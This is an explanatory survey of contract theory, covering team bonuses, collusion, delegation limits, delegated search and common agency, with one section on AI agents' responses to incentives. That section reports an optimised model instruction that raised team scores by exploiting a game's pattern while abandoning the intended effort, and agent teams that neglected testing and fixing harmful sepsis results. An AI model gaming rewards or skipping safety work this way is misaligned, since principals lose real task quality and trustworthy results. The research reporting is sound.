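We assume an agent works when the two gains are equal, since a slightly higher bonus would break the tie. With bonuses of 2 each, both agents working is an equilibrium, but so is both shirking, because an agent does better by shirking if it expects its colleague to shirk.

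A bonus of 4 is enough to make one agent work whatever the other does. Knowing this, the other agent will work for a bonus of 2. The cheapest contract that rules out joint shirking therefore pays 4 to one agent and 2 to the other, even though the two are identical. Splitting the 6 equally would not rule it out, because an agent with a bonus of 3 whose colleague shirks gets 0.5 from working and 0.75 from shirking. Equal bonuses would have to be 4 each, or 8 in total.

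Winter proved that every agent must receive a different bonus if and only if there are increasing returns, meaning that each additional worker adds more than the one before. Here the first worker raises the chance of success by 1/4 and the second by 1/2. Yildirim (2023), in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, shows that the principal may also gain by paying one agent more when agents' efforts can replace each other. The unequal pay creates a leader who overworks and followers who underwork.

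In one experiment, lower-paid workers made an effort more often when a colleague's bonus was higher than when it was equally low, despite the risk that they would resent the difference. Fischer and Steiger (2009), in *Exploring the Effects of Unequal and Secretive Pay*, studied students in Germany over 15 rounds, with bonuses of 21 or 42 and an effort cost of 9. When another student had set the bonuses and both workers could see them, a worker on 21 made the effort 54% of the time if the colleague was on 42 and 25% of the time if the colleague was also on 21. The 54% rate rose with experience.

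The students resented low pay, but not inequality itself. Those with a bonus of 21 worked more when a random draw had set the bonuses than when a person had, and in the random case a better-paid colleague made no significant difference. Still, 54% is well short of the 100% the theory predicts, so a principal who relied on the cheapest contract would often have been disappointed.

### Computing contracts for large teams

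With many agents, the principal must also decide which of them to motivate. Suppose success is worth 1 and three agents can each raise its probability by 0.3 at a cost of 0.09. If the principal pays each agent a share of the value of success, an agent works when its share times its contribution covers its cost, so it needs a share of 0.09/0.3 = 0.3. The principal's profit is:

profit = (1 − total shares) × probability of success

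This gives the principal 0.21 with one agent, 0.24 with two and 0.09 with three. The principal therefore motivates two agents, although the third would add 0.3 of value for a cost of 0.09. With 30 different agents, the principal would have over a billion possible teams to compare, and an agent's contribution could depend on who else is working.

*Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra, Feldman and Kesselheim, 2023) studies how close a fast algorithm can get to the most profitable contract. If agents add less the more colleagues they have, a fast algorithm can always find a contract that earns at least a fixed fraction of the best possible profit. But if the principal knows only that two groups together never achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than roughly 1/√n of the best profit with n agents, even in cases that almost meet the first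 condition. Neither result covers projects like Winter's, where one agent's effort makes another's more valuable.

Checking results costs money too. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who can't see which model an AI provider is running. The customer makes a cheap check first, such as measuring an answer's length, and then decides whether to pay for a better one, such as a human review. In general, even getting within a constant factor of the best contract is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method. But a fast algorithm can find the best contract if the provider has only a few models. If the two checks are independent, a fast algorithm can also find the cheapest contract that makes the provider use its most expensive model.

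Inspection can also use up all the gains. In one example from Saig and colleagues, good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, but the only informative check costs another 1, which leaves the customer with nothing. In theory, the customer could reduce the cost of checking almost to zero by checking at random, very rarely, and promising an enormous payment for passing. Saig and colleagues limit such promises to keep the model realistic. These results are for a single agent. With a team, the customer would also have to choose whom to pay.

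### Side deals between agents

Agents often know more about each other's work than the principal does. *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* notes that organisations increasingly base pay on colleagues' evaluations for this reason. But colleagues may trade favourable evaluations.

In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) analyse a client who employs an architect and a builder. Suppose their project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.6 if only the builder shirks, 0.4 if only the architect shirks, and 0.2 if both shirk. Effort costs the architect 8 and the builder 10, and neither can pay a fine.

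The builder's effort raises the chance of success by 0.2, so the builder needs a success bonus of 10/0.2 = 50. By the same reasoning the architect needs 8/0.4 = 20, and the client's expected cost is 0.8 × 70 = 56.

But the builder can see whether the blueprint is good. If the client asks the builder and pays the architect only after a favourable report, a bonus of 10 covers the architect's cost of effort, and the expected cost to the client falls to 48. The builder's pay doesn't depend on the report, so the builder has no reason to lie, but also loses nothing by lying for a bribe. An architect who shirks can expect 0.4 × 10 = 4 if the builder lies for them, whereas honest work leaves nothing after the cost of effort. The architect can therefore shirk and offer the builder part of the bonus as a bribe.

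One response is to design the contract so that the agents have no side deal they would all want to sign. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed this collusion-proofness approach for agents who each know only their own costs. Such agents have trouble colluding because they can mislead each other about their costs, just as they can mislead the principal. The principal can exploit this, although the need to prevent side deals still limits which contracts it can offer. Baliga and Sjöström report that Laffont and Martimort found that if the principal cannot tailor contracts to particular agents, delegating the contracting to an agent is strictly better than dealing with all of them centrally.

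Delegation also solves the architect problem. The client promises the builder 60 for success and has the builder hire the architect. If the builder pays the architect 10 for a good blueprint, the builder expects 0.8 × 50 − 10 = 30. With a bad blueprint, the builder could keep all 60 but would expect at most 0.4 × 60 − 10 = 14. The builder therefore insists on a good blueprint, and the client again pays 48 on average, without asking for any reports.

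Baliga and Sjöström prove that when agents can collude and reports and wages are public, some contract without reports always does at least as well as any contract with them. A client who hires an architect and a builder shouldn't always put the builder in charge. If the architect's effort is expensive, a builder who controls the money may prefer to save it and accept a bad blueprint. The architect may have more reason to work if put in charge, because a good blueprint can make the builder cheaper to motivate. In other cases the client should pay both directly.

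Secrecy can sometimes prevent collusion. If the client pays random wages in secret, an agent who promised a bribe can always claim to have received nothing, so nobody will trust the promise. But courts may find random wages hard to enforce. If the agents report on each other in secret, the client could persuade one to give the other a bad report and so avoid paying the other's wages.

Side deals can also help a principal. If the two agents who shared output equally could watch each other and sign a binding agreement, they would both agree to an effort of 1, and the surplus would rise from 3/4 to 1. Itoh finds that side deals help the principal only if the agents can observe something about each other's work that the principal can't. Again, the correlation between their luck must be low. Otherwise the principal would do better to compare the agents, and colluding agents can undermine comparison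 more easily than other schemes, by all slacking equally or by having the winner share the prize. Agents who work together repeatedly may not need a signed agreement, since each can punish a colleague's slacking by slacking later.

### How AI agents respond to incentives

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmstrom's problem into a text game for AI agents. Each agent can answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee to learn which of a colleague's options is unsafe. If it then warns the colleague, the colleague can choose safely and earn the team a shared reward.

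In the main test of incentives, Malenfant scripted the colleague's behaviour and varied the fee and the agent's share of a team reward worth 1 in total. Looking up the colleague's hazard pays for the agent if:

agent's share > 0.35 + fee

With a fee of 0.10, an agent with a 40% share is better off keeping its own reward, even though the team would gain 1 at a cost of 0.45. Each model made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol (average error 0.013), Claude Opus 4.8 (0.030) and Nemotron-3 Ultra (0.024) switched close to the predicted share. Sol always looked up the hazard when its share was just above the threshold, but never when it was just below.

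Self-interest doesn't explain everything the models did. Opus 4.8 looked up the hazard in 46% of the cases where this lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 98%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Their explanations sometimes mentioned protecting the colleague. But in the full game, where its colleague was another AI agent rather than a script, Fable looked up the hazard in only 56% of cases when this was free and 6% when the fee was 0.15. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent that helps in one test will help in a slightly different one.

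Rewarding the team's result can also teach agents to skip the effort. Malenfant let an automated method rewrite the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while lookups fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on the most attractive option in the game always being the unsafe one. Success dropped to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A second method rewarded lookups only for the difference they made to the result, and the agents it trained kept using them after the pattern changed.

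An AI provider can also save effort by using a cheaper model. In Sreenivas and Larson (2026), *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, the provider receives a share of the value of its answers and secretly chooses both a model and how many tokens, or pieces of text, to spend on reasoning. More tokens improve accuracy, but by less and less. For each model, let τ be the share at which running it starts to pay. If a provider uses that model at a share α, then:

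accuracy = highest possible accuracy × (1 − τ/α)

The customer keeps 1 − α of the value, so for a given model it does best by setting α = √τ. But the customer can't choose the model. Suppose a cheap model can reach 60% accuracy and has τ = 0.04, while a better one can reach 90% and has τ = 0.09. The provider uses the cheap model unless α is at least about 42%.

| Arrangement | Provider's share | Accuracy | Customer keeps |
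|---|---|---|---|
| Provider uses the cheap model | 20% | 48% | 38.4 |
| Provider chooses the better model | 42% | 71% | 41.2 |
| Customer could insist on the better model | 30% | 63% | 44.1 |

The customer should therefore offer 42%. Hiding the choice of model leaves it 2.9 worse off, even though the answers are more accurate than they would be if it could insist on the better model. Sreenivas and Larson estimated such curves for six pairs of real models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. They then had simple learning algorithms play the customer and the provider, and the algorithms settled close to the predicted contract. This shows that the parties can find the contract by trial and error, but not that a commercial provider would behave the same way.

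Better pay won't help if agents neglect a task because they think it belongs to someone else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams with a common goal and no private rewards in *Aligning AI Teams*. The agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight programmers running on the same model.

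With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A principal therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its members' capabilities.

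The teams tested the complete sepsis program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. Statistically, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage. The link was much weaker in the news task, where these differences consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. Across models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable remedy in both tasks. Catching more cases also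 meant treating more patients, which raised costs. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built from other companies' models may need a different remedy.

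## Limiting what an agent may do when pay is not available

A principal can't always pay an agent for results, but it can still limit what the agent may do. A regulator, for example, can approve or block a merger but can't pay the companies a bonus for proposing a better one. Bengt Holmstrom studied such limits in his 1977 doctoral thesis. In his delegation problem, the agent has a different aim from the principal and knows something relevant that the principal doesn't. The principal fixes a set of permitted decisions in advance, and the agent chooses from it.

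### The best cap on a biased agent

Suppose a bakery owner lets a manager order the flour, because only the manager can see how much the bakery needs. The need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 tonne. The owner wants to order exactly what the bakery needs, but the manager hates running out and always wants to order b tonnes more. Each person's loss is the squared difference between the actual order and the order that person wants.

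Under a cap of c, the manager orders b too much whenever the need is below c − b, and orders c otherwise. The owner's expected loss is:

expected loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The first term covers needs low enough for the manager to choose freely, and the second covers the rest. As the cap rises, the loss changes at a rate of b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The loss is then b² − 4b³/3.

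| Manager's bias b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss if the owner always orders 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.4, giving the manager full freedom is worse than ignoring the manager, but delegating with a cap is still slightly better than either. If the bias is 0.5 or more, the owner should order half a tonne every time.

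There is a quicker way to find the cap. Ball and Gao (2023) explain in *Benefiting from Bias* that the best cap is the decision the principal would make knowing only that the cap binds. With a bias of 0.2, a cap of 0.8 binds when the need is above 0.6, and the average need in those cases is also 0.8.

### Ranges and gaps

The owner could also forbid a middle range of orders, such as those between 0.4 and 0.6. A manager who wanted 0.47 would then order 0.4, and one who wanted 0.55 would order 0.6. The manager would still order 0.2 too much on average, and the orders would match the need less closely. When the manager's preferred order falls in the forbidden range, the owner's average loss rises from 0.040 to 0.043.

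A gap can help if it pushes orders down much more often than up, which requires low needs to be much more common than slightly higher ones. In Ball and Gao's version of the condition, a manager with a bias of 0.2 should have a continuous range of choices as long as the likelihood of a need never falls fast enough to halve within 0.14 tonnes. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) give general conditions under which a range is best and show that these conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are similar enough. They apply their results to price regulation of a monopolist and to the rules of legislatures.

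Caps fail when the agent's bias varies strongly with the state. For example, a timid manager may want to order half a tonne plus only a quarter of the difference between the need and half a tonne. Unrestricted, the manager orders between 0.375 and 0.625 tonnes, and the owner's loss is 0.047. A cap or a floor won't help, because the orders are already too close to the middle. But if the owner permits only orders of 0.25 or 0.75 tonnes, the manager picks the larger one whenever the need is above half a tonne, and the loss falls to 0.021. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) gives conditions under which it is best to offer separate options like these, or a mixture of options and ranges. One real example is a hospital that makes volunteers choose from fixed shifts.

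Gaps also help when only a few states are possible. If the need is always 0, 0.5 or 1, the owner can permit only those three orders. A manager with a bias of 0.2 wants 0.2, 0.7 or 1.2, so the permitted order closest to what the manager wants always matches the need. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, compare this with a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors who can't agree on murder may be tempted to compromise on manslaughter, so the judge tells them to convict on the lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed it.

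### Accepting or rejecting a proposal

Sometimes the principal doesn't know the options and needs the agent to find them. Suppose a tenant asks a letting agent to view ten flats and propose one. Each flat's value to the tenant is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 and is unrelated to the agent's commission. If the tenant will accept any flat, the agent proposes the one with the highest commission, which is worth 50 to the tenant on average.

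Now suppose the tenant promises to reject any flat worth less than 70. The chance that all ten flats fall short is only 3%. Otherwise the agent proposes an acceptable flat, worth 85 on average, so the tenant expects about 83. A tenant who could view all ten flats would expect 91.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, prove that some threshold gives the principal at least half of what they could expect from searching in person, however badly the agent's interests conflict with theirs. Let M be the expected value of the best flat, and let T be the threshold that the best flat exceeds half the time.

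- The tenant gets an acceptable flat half the time, and it is worth at least T. This contributes T/2.
- When a flat clears the threshold, there is at least an even chance that no other flat does. The agent must then propose it, and the tenant gets everything it is worth above T. This contributes at least (M − T)/2.

The total is at least M/2. The proof adapts a theorem about a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or leave each. If we order the flats by the agent's commission, highest first, the agent proposes the first acceptable one, just as the gambler takes the first prize above a threshold. When the two parties' values are independent and vary continuously, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e of M, or about 63%.

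The tenant needs to know how many flats the agent will view and how their values are distributed, but not what the agent earns from each. The tenant must also be able to check the proposed flat. Under these conditions, asking for several proposals or a longer report can't improve on the best rule for accepting a single proposal.

### Competing proposals

Competition from a second letting agent gives the first a reason to propose better flats. Suppose the first agent's flats are worth 90, 78 and 60 to the tenant, and the second agent's best flat is worth 75. If the tenant takes the better proposal and the agents know each other's flats, the first agent must propose a flat worth at least 75 to be sure of winning. It may still propose the 78 instead of the 90 if the 78 brings a higher commission.

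*Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) proves that in every equilibrium of this kind, the principal expects at least the value of the second-best agent's best option. The principal does not need to know the distribution, because it can accept whichever proposal is best.

| Arrangement | Tenant's expected value |
|---|---|
| One agent with ten flats, no threshold | 50 |
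| One agent with ten flats, threshold of 70 | 83 |
| Two agents with ten flats each, no threshold | At least 87 |
| One agent with twenty flats, threshold of 80 | 89 |
| Tenant views all twenty flats | 95 |

Competition does little if one agent has all the good flats, because the other agent's flats are easy to beat. It can also fail if the agents don't know which flats their rivals have found. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct cases in which every agent then proposes the option that is worst for the principal. An agent may risk proposing an option it values highly instead of one that is more likely to be chosen but that it values little.

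The fourth row of the table suggests that much of the benefit comes from having more flats to choose from. *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2024) shows more generally that if k agents have equally good prospects, a threshold limits the principal's loss to a fraction of order (ln k)/k of what it could get by searching itself. This holds even if the agents try to harm the principal, provided they still want some chance of winning. No rule can make the loss shrink faster than 1/k in general. If the agents' prospects differ, the principal is guaranteed only half of what it could get by searching itself, since a single agent may hold everything of value.

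Bechtel and Dughmi also assume that the agents can't collude. If two letting agents agreed to propose only the worst flats the tenant would accept, the tenant would lose the benefit of competition but could still enforce a threshold.

### Limits across many decisions

The bakery owner needs to know the manager's bias to calculate the cap. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that if the principal doesn't know the bias and large errors hurt the principal badly enough, it is best to set a single cap for every agent instead of offering a choice of terms. When there are several decisions, the owner can do better by making the manager trade one order off against another.

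Suppose the manager orders for nine branches with independent needs. The owner asks only for a ranking of the branches by need, and sends 0.1 tonnes to the lowest, 0.2 to the next and so on, up to 0.9. A manager who wants larger orders for busier branches will rank them honestly, whatever the size or direction of the bias. Schools do the same when they tell teachers to give an A to the top tenth of a class. Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, calculates that with N such decisions, ranking achieves (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the possible gain from delegation. With nine branches that is 80%, and the average loss per branch is 0.017. Under separate caps, a manager with a bias of 0.2 would produce an average loss of 0.029.

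A budget works even better if the bias is the same for every branch. The owner lets the manager choose any orders that add up to 4.5 tonnes. The manager would like b more for each branch, but can't raise one order without lowering another, so the best plan is:

order for a branch = its need + (4.5 − total need)/9

The average loss no longer depends on the bias and falls to 1/(12N), or 0.009, ignoring the occasional branch whose order would be negative. But a budget wouldn't restrain the timid manager, who could meet it by sending about half a tonne to every branch. Frankel's remedy for that kind of bias is to fix the spread of the orders as well as their total.

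If the manager must order for each branch before learning the next one's need, the manager cannot rank all the branches. The owner can instead issue a quota, a list of nine amounts that the manager crosses off as the orders go out. A quota requires the owner's and manager's preferences to agree more closely, because the manager has to weigh a known need against needs that are still uncertain. Frankel proves that rankings and quotas best protect the principal against the worst possible agent when the principal knows very little about the agent's preferences.

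An owner who knows that a manager always orders too much can set a budget and let the manager spend any amount up to it. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that a cap on the weighted average of an agent's decisions can be optimal when the agent's biases are constant, and comes close to the ideal result when there are many independent decisions. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, shows that when an agent divides a fixed sum between categories, the principal may want a floor or cap on a category they agree on, to curb the effects of their conflict over another.

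### Limits on the deals an agent can offer

Many agents make deals with outsiders whom the principal never meets. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, consider a principal who can only restrict the menus of deals that its agent may offer to another party. They prove that such restrictions can achieve a result if and only if a central mechanism, in which both report directly to the principal, could achieve it under these conditions:

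- The agent does best on average by reporting honestly, and doesn't expect to lose by taking part.
- For the other party, honest reporting is a dominant strategy and taking part never causes a loss, whatever the agent knows.

The other party needs the stronger guarantee because the menu can reveal the agent's private information. A supplier who sees a generous offer may realise that the buyer is desperate, and honesty must still be the supplier's best choice once they know this.

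For example, suppose a company lets one of its divisions buy a custom part. The part's value to the division and the supplier's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $300, and each side knows only its own figure. The company values the part at 80% of what the division does, because it has other uses for the money. The division names a price, and the supplier accepts if the price covers its cost. A division that values the part at $240 gains most on average by offering half that amount, $120, but the company would prefer an offer of $96.

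The company does best to cap the price at $100. The cap binds when the part is worth more than $200 to the division. Such parts are worth $200 to the company on average, so the company itself would offer $100 for them. The cap raises the company's expected gain from $15.00 to $15.56. If the company knew the part's value and set the price itself, its expected gain would be $16.00.

In Thereze and Vaidya's own example, the quantity can also vary. The company should let the division offer the menu of prices and quantities it prefers, subject to a cap on expected spending. If high-cost suppliers are more common than low-cost ones, the company can simply set a maximum price for each quantity.

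Acting through an agent sometimes rules out results that a central mechanism could achieve. Suppose two partners own a firm and the one who values it more should buy the other out. If neither owns more than three-quarters and their values follow the same distribution, a central mechanism can always arrange this without a subsidy. If one partner instead has to make offers to the other, no restriction on the offers achieves this result, however the two divide the shares.

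### Surprises and hidden actions

The best limit depends on which states the principal thinks possible. Suppose a rival bakery closes and the need jumps to 1.5 tonnes. A manager capped at 0.8 tonnes would order 0.7 too little, for a loss of 0.49, while an unrestricted manager with a bias of 0.2 would order 1.7, for a loss of 0.04. If this happens more often than about once in 43 orders, the principal does better without the cap.

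Limits also work only on actions the principal can observe. A cap on flour has no effect if the manager can record extra flour as catering supplies. A threshold does not guarantee a thorough search either. If the letting agent secretly views two flats instead of ten, the chance of finding one worth 70 falls to 51%, and the tenant's expected value drops to 43, which is less than with no threshold.

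The principal can also encourage the agent to gather information by forbidding the decisions the agent would make without it. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent starts out as ignorant as the principal and can learn the state through effort. A manager with a bias of 0.2 who hasn't checked the stock would order 0.7 tonnes, so the owner may forbid orders close to 0.7 to make guessing less attractive. For some levels of required effort, the owner prefers a slightly biased manager to an unbiased one. An unbiased manager would guess 0.5, which is also the owner's best guess, so forbidding it hurts them both. The biased manager's guess is too high for the owner, who therefore loses less by forbidding it.

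## Designing incentives when several principals share agents

The contracts and limits described so far assume a single principal. In common agency, several principals share an agent, and each chooses its offer without regard to the effect on the others. Their separate offers still sometimes lead to the best joint result.

### A menu auction

Suppose a bakery and a bar share a courtyard, and a caretaker who cares only about money decides when to open it. Each business promises the caretaker a payment for each possible opening time, then pays what it promised for the time the caretaker picks. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, call this a first-price menu auction. They assume that the principals, here the bakery and the bar, know each other's values.

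| Opening time | Value to bakery | Value to bar | Bakery's offer | Bar's offer | Caretaker's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | $8 | $0 | $4 | $0 | $4 |
| Evening | $0 | $7 | $0 | $4 | $4 |
| Afternoon | $5 | $6 | $1 | $3 | $4 |

The offers in the table are truthful, meaning that each principal's offers differ between options by as much as its values do, except that no offer falls below zero. The morning is worth $3 more to the bakery than the afternoon, so the bakery offers $3 more for it. The caretaker earns $4 from every option and opens in the afternoon. An extra cent from either principal would break the tie. The bakery keeps $4 and the bar keeps $3.

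Neither the bakery nor the bar can do better by changing only its own offer. If the bakery offered less than $1 for the afternoon, the caretaker would take the bar's $4 and open in the evening. The bakery could buy the morning instead, but it would have to pay $4 and would still keep only $4.

Each principal pays what its presence costs the other, as in the VCG mechanism. Without the bakery, the courtyard would open in the evening, which is worth $1 more to the bar than the afternoon, so the bakery pays $1. The bar pays $3 for the same reason. Unlike in VCG, a principal has to know the other's values to work out what to offer.

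Truthful offers always lead to the option with the highest total value. Suppose the caretaker opened in the morning, which is worth 8 to the principals in total, for a total payment of P. The principals would keep 8 − P between them. A truthful offer never leaves a principal with more from a rejected option than from the chosen one, so their offers for the afternoon, which is worth 11 in total, would add up to at least 11 − (8 − P) = P + 3. The caretaker would choose the afternoon because it pays at least 3 more.

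The caretaker's pay is $8 + $7 − $11 = $4, and it rises with the conflict between the principals. If the morning became worth $9 to the bakery, the bakery would still keep $4, but the bar would keep only $2 and the caretaker would get $5.

Not every equilibrium is truthful. Suppose the bakery offers $7 only for the morning and the bar offers $7 only for the evening. The caretaker opens in the morning, so the bakery keeps $1 and the bar gets nothing. Neither can switch the caretaker to the afternoon on its own, because that would cost $7 and the afternoon is worth at most $6 to either of them. Bernheim and Whinston show that if the principals can talk beforehand, even without binding promises, the outcomes that survive are exactly the truthful ones.

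### Hidden effort, private costs and unseen deals

In the courtyard example, the two principals know each other's values and can see when the courtyard opens. Efficiency is much harder to achieve when any of this information is missing.

Hidden effort is one problem. In the earlier model where output is effort plus luck and rσ² = 1, a single principal gives the agent half of the output. Now let two principals each receive half of the output's value and separately offer the agent a share. If one offers b′ and the other brings the total share to B, the agent's effort is B, and the second principal and the agent together gain:

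joint gain = B/2 + b′B − B²

This is highest when B = (1/2 + b′)/2, so in equilibrium each principal offers 1/6. The agent's effort falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the total surplus from 0.25 to 0.22, because each principal ignores the 1/3 that the other would keep from an extra unit of effort. With n principals the total share is 1/(1 + nrσ²), so the loss disappears if the agent doesn't mind risk. This fits the general result in Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* that separate offers produce the efficient action only when the principals, acting together, could get it for no more than they would pay if they could observe what the agent does.

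Private information causes a similar loss. Two neighbours each value the removal of a tree at $60, and a contractor's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $120. The neighbours' best joint offer is $60, which the contractor accepts half the time. If they make separate offers, each offers $20 and hopes that the other will pay more. The total is then $40, which the contractor accepts only a third of the time, although removing the tree is always worth the cost.

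The third problem is that a principal may see only its own dealings with the agent. *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models* (2020) calls this private common agency, and notes that sellers often can't observe a buyer's trades with others and that regulations may forbid contracts based on them. Suppose a broker can run a campaign that earns one manufacturer $6 and costs a rival $8. The rival would pay the broker to refuse the campaign if it could see whether the campaign ran. But if it sees only its own sales, it can't make the payment depend on the refusal, so the broker runs the campaign for a small fee.

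### Why asking for the agent's type is not enough

The revelation principle fails with rival principals because an agent knows what the other principals have offered as well as its own type, and its best message to one principal can depend on those offers.

Suppose two clients share a programmer who has two free days and no other work. One day of work is worth $250 to either client, and a second day adds only $50. Each client offers $100 for one day or $200 for both. The programmer works a day for each client and earns $200. If either client offered less than $100 for one day, the programmer would work both days for the other, so neither lowers its offer.

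The clients already know the programmer's type, so a mechanism based only on that type could offer just one deal, such as $100 for a day's work. Either client could then cut its pay almost to zero, because the programmer would have no better use for that day. The two-day offer keeps wages up even though the programmer never accepts it.

*The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) shows that the revelation principle can be replaced here by what economists now usually call the menu theorem. With a single agent, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanisms, however complicated, is also an equilibrium outcome when each principal offers a menu and lets the agent choose. This is because each principal can offer a menu of every result that some message to that principal could produce. Choosing an item is then the same as sending the message that leads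 to it.

The theorem doesn't identify which menus principals will offer. In *Decomposing Common Agency*, Feng (2026) simplifies that problem by working out, for each item on one principal's menu, the agent's best choices from the other menus. Each principal then faces an ordinary problem with one agent. The method finds equilibria in which each menu item is chosen by at least one type of agent, so it can miss equilibria that depend on unused items, like the two-day offer.

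The menu theorem also assumes that the agent's choice determines what the principal does. Some contracts, such as adjustable-rate mortgages, leave the principal discretion. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (Han and Xiong, 2022) studies four versions of a game in which principals have such discretion. The versions differ in whether offers and messages are public. The menu theorem fails in three of them and holds only partly in the fourth.

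With several agents, menus are not enough, because one agent's message can change what another agent gets. Yamashita (2010), in *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*, proves that each principal has a threshold payoff, and that a pure-strategy equilibrium can produce an outcome if and only if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is incentive compatible for the agents.
- Every principal gets at least its threshold.

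To support such an outcome, each principal lets the agents recommend what it should do and follows the majority. If one principal changes its offer, the agents recommend that the others punish it. With three agents, no single agent can overturn a recommendation the other two make, so each is willing to make the same one.

*A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms*, by Peters and Troncoso Valverde, shows that rival principals can support at least every outcome that a single designer could, including some that look like collusion. Because this range is so wide, the theorem is less useful for predicting what will happen than for showing what is possible. Han and Xiong discuss an objection by the economist Balázs Szentes, who argued that principals would not agree to follow the agents' recommendations if they could do better by keeping some discretion.

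### Games played through agents

*Games Played through Agents* (Prat and Rustichini, 2001) studies several principals who each pay several agents. A payment to an agent can depend only on what that agent does. The agents care about their own actions and pay, but not about what other agents do.

In the example below, agent A can stay neutral or favour firm 1, and agent B can stay neutral or favour firm 2. The agents care only about money. The table lists firm 1's gain first.

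| | B stays neutral | B favours firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays neutral | 40, 40 | 0, 60 |
| A favours firm 1 | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

In one equilibrium, firm 1 offers A 20 to favour it and B 20 to stay neutral, while firm 2 offers B 20 to favour it and A 20 to stay neutral. Each agent earns 20 either way, and both stay neutral. Each firm keeps 20. Firm 1 could get 60 by outbidding firm 2 for A, but it would have to pay 20 to each agent and would again keep 20.

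Prat and Rustichini prove that every pure-strategy equilibrium is efficient if each agent has two actions and cares only about money. But efficiency here includes the agents' pay as well as the principals' gains. Suppose the bicycle agents cared only about money and took payments from both sides. In one equilibrium, Celine and Rowan each pay the other's agent $10 to be candid. Each keeps $10, less than the $15 each would get if both agents were loyal and bluffed.

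Some games have no efficient equilibrium. Suppose a reform is worth $100 to one lobby and needs the approval of two officials, while blocking it is worth $60 to another lobby. The opponents need to win over only one official, so to be safe the supporters would have to offer each official $60. The total of $120 is more than the reform is worth to them. With a single official, the supporters could pay $60 and win. Prat and Rustichini show that this kind of inefficiency requires both several principals and several agents.

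### Agents who report a principal's deviation

Han and Leal (2024), in *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents*, let the principals' payments depend on what the agents report about rival offers. Each principal announces one set of payments for normal times and another to punish a rival that changes its offer. It can't see its rival's offer, so it asks the agents. If most of them report a change, the punishment applies. If there are two agents and they disagree, that principal pays them nothing. (Contracts that referred directly to other contracts would not need the agents' reports.)

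If agents report honestly, these mechanisms can support any outcome in which the agents' actions are best responses to the payments and each principal gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. But agents may collude to lie when the punishment pays them more. Two sellers could also use these mechanisms to keep prices high, with each promising to drop its price to cost if buyers report that the other has undercut it.

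Han and Leal tested the mechanism with 214 participants at McMaster University in Canada. In the main treatment, groups of two principals and two agents played 16 paid rounds together. Half of the rounds used the game in the table above, and the other half used the same game with 90 in place of each 60. Each principal announced its two payment schedules, saw the other principal's, and could then replace its own with a fixed offer. The agents saw everything and reported to each principal whether the other principal had switched. In a second treatment, computerised agents always reported honestly.

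| Reports to a principal that had kept its mechanism | Share |
|---|---|
| Both agents honest | 67.3% |
| One honest, one false | 26.1% |
| Both agents false | 6.6% |

About 29% of the agents never lied, and another 15% lied less than a tenth of the time. Joint lies were 7.4 percentage points more likely when both agents stood to gain from them. Han and Leal estimate that if both agents had had this incentive in every round, the chance of a joint lie would have risen from about 9% at the start to almost 20% by the end. Lying didn't pay overall, since agents in groups with no joint lies earned about 8% more than the others.

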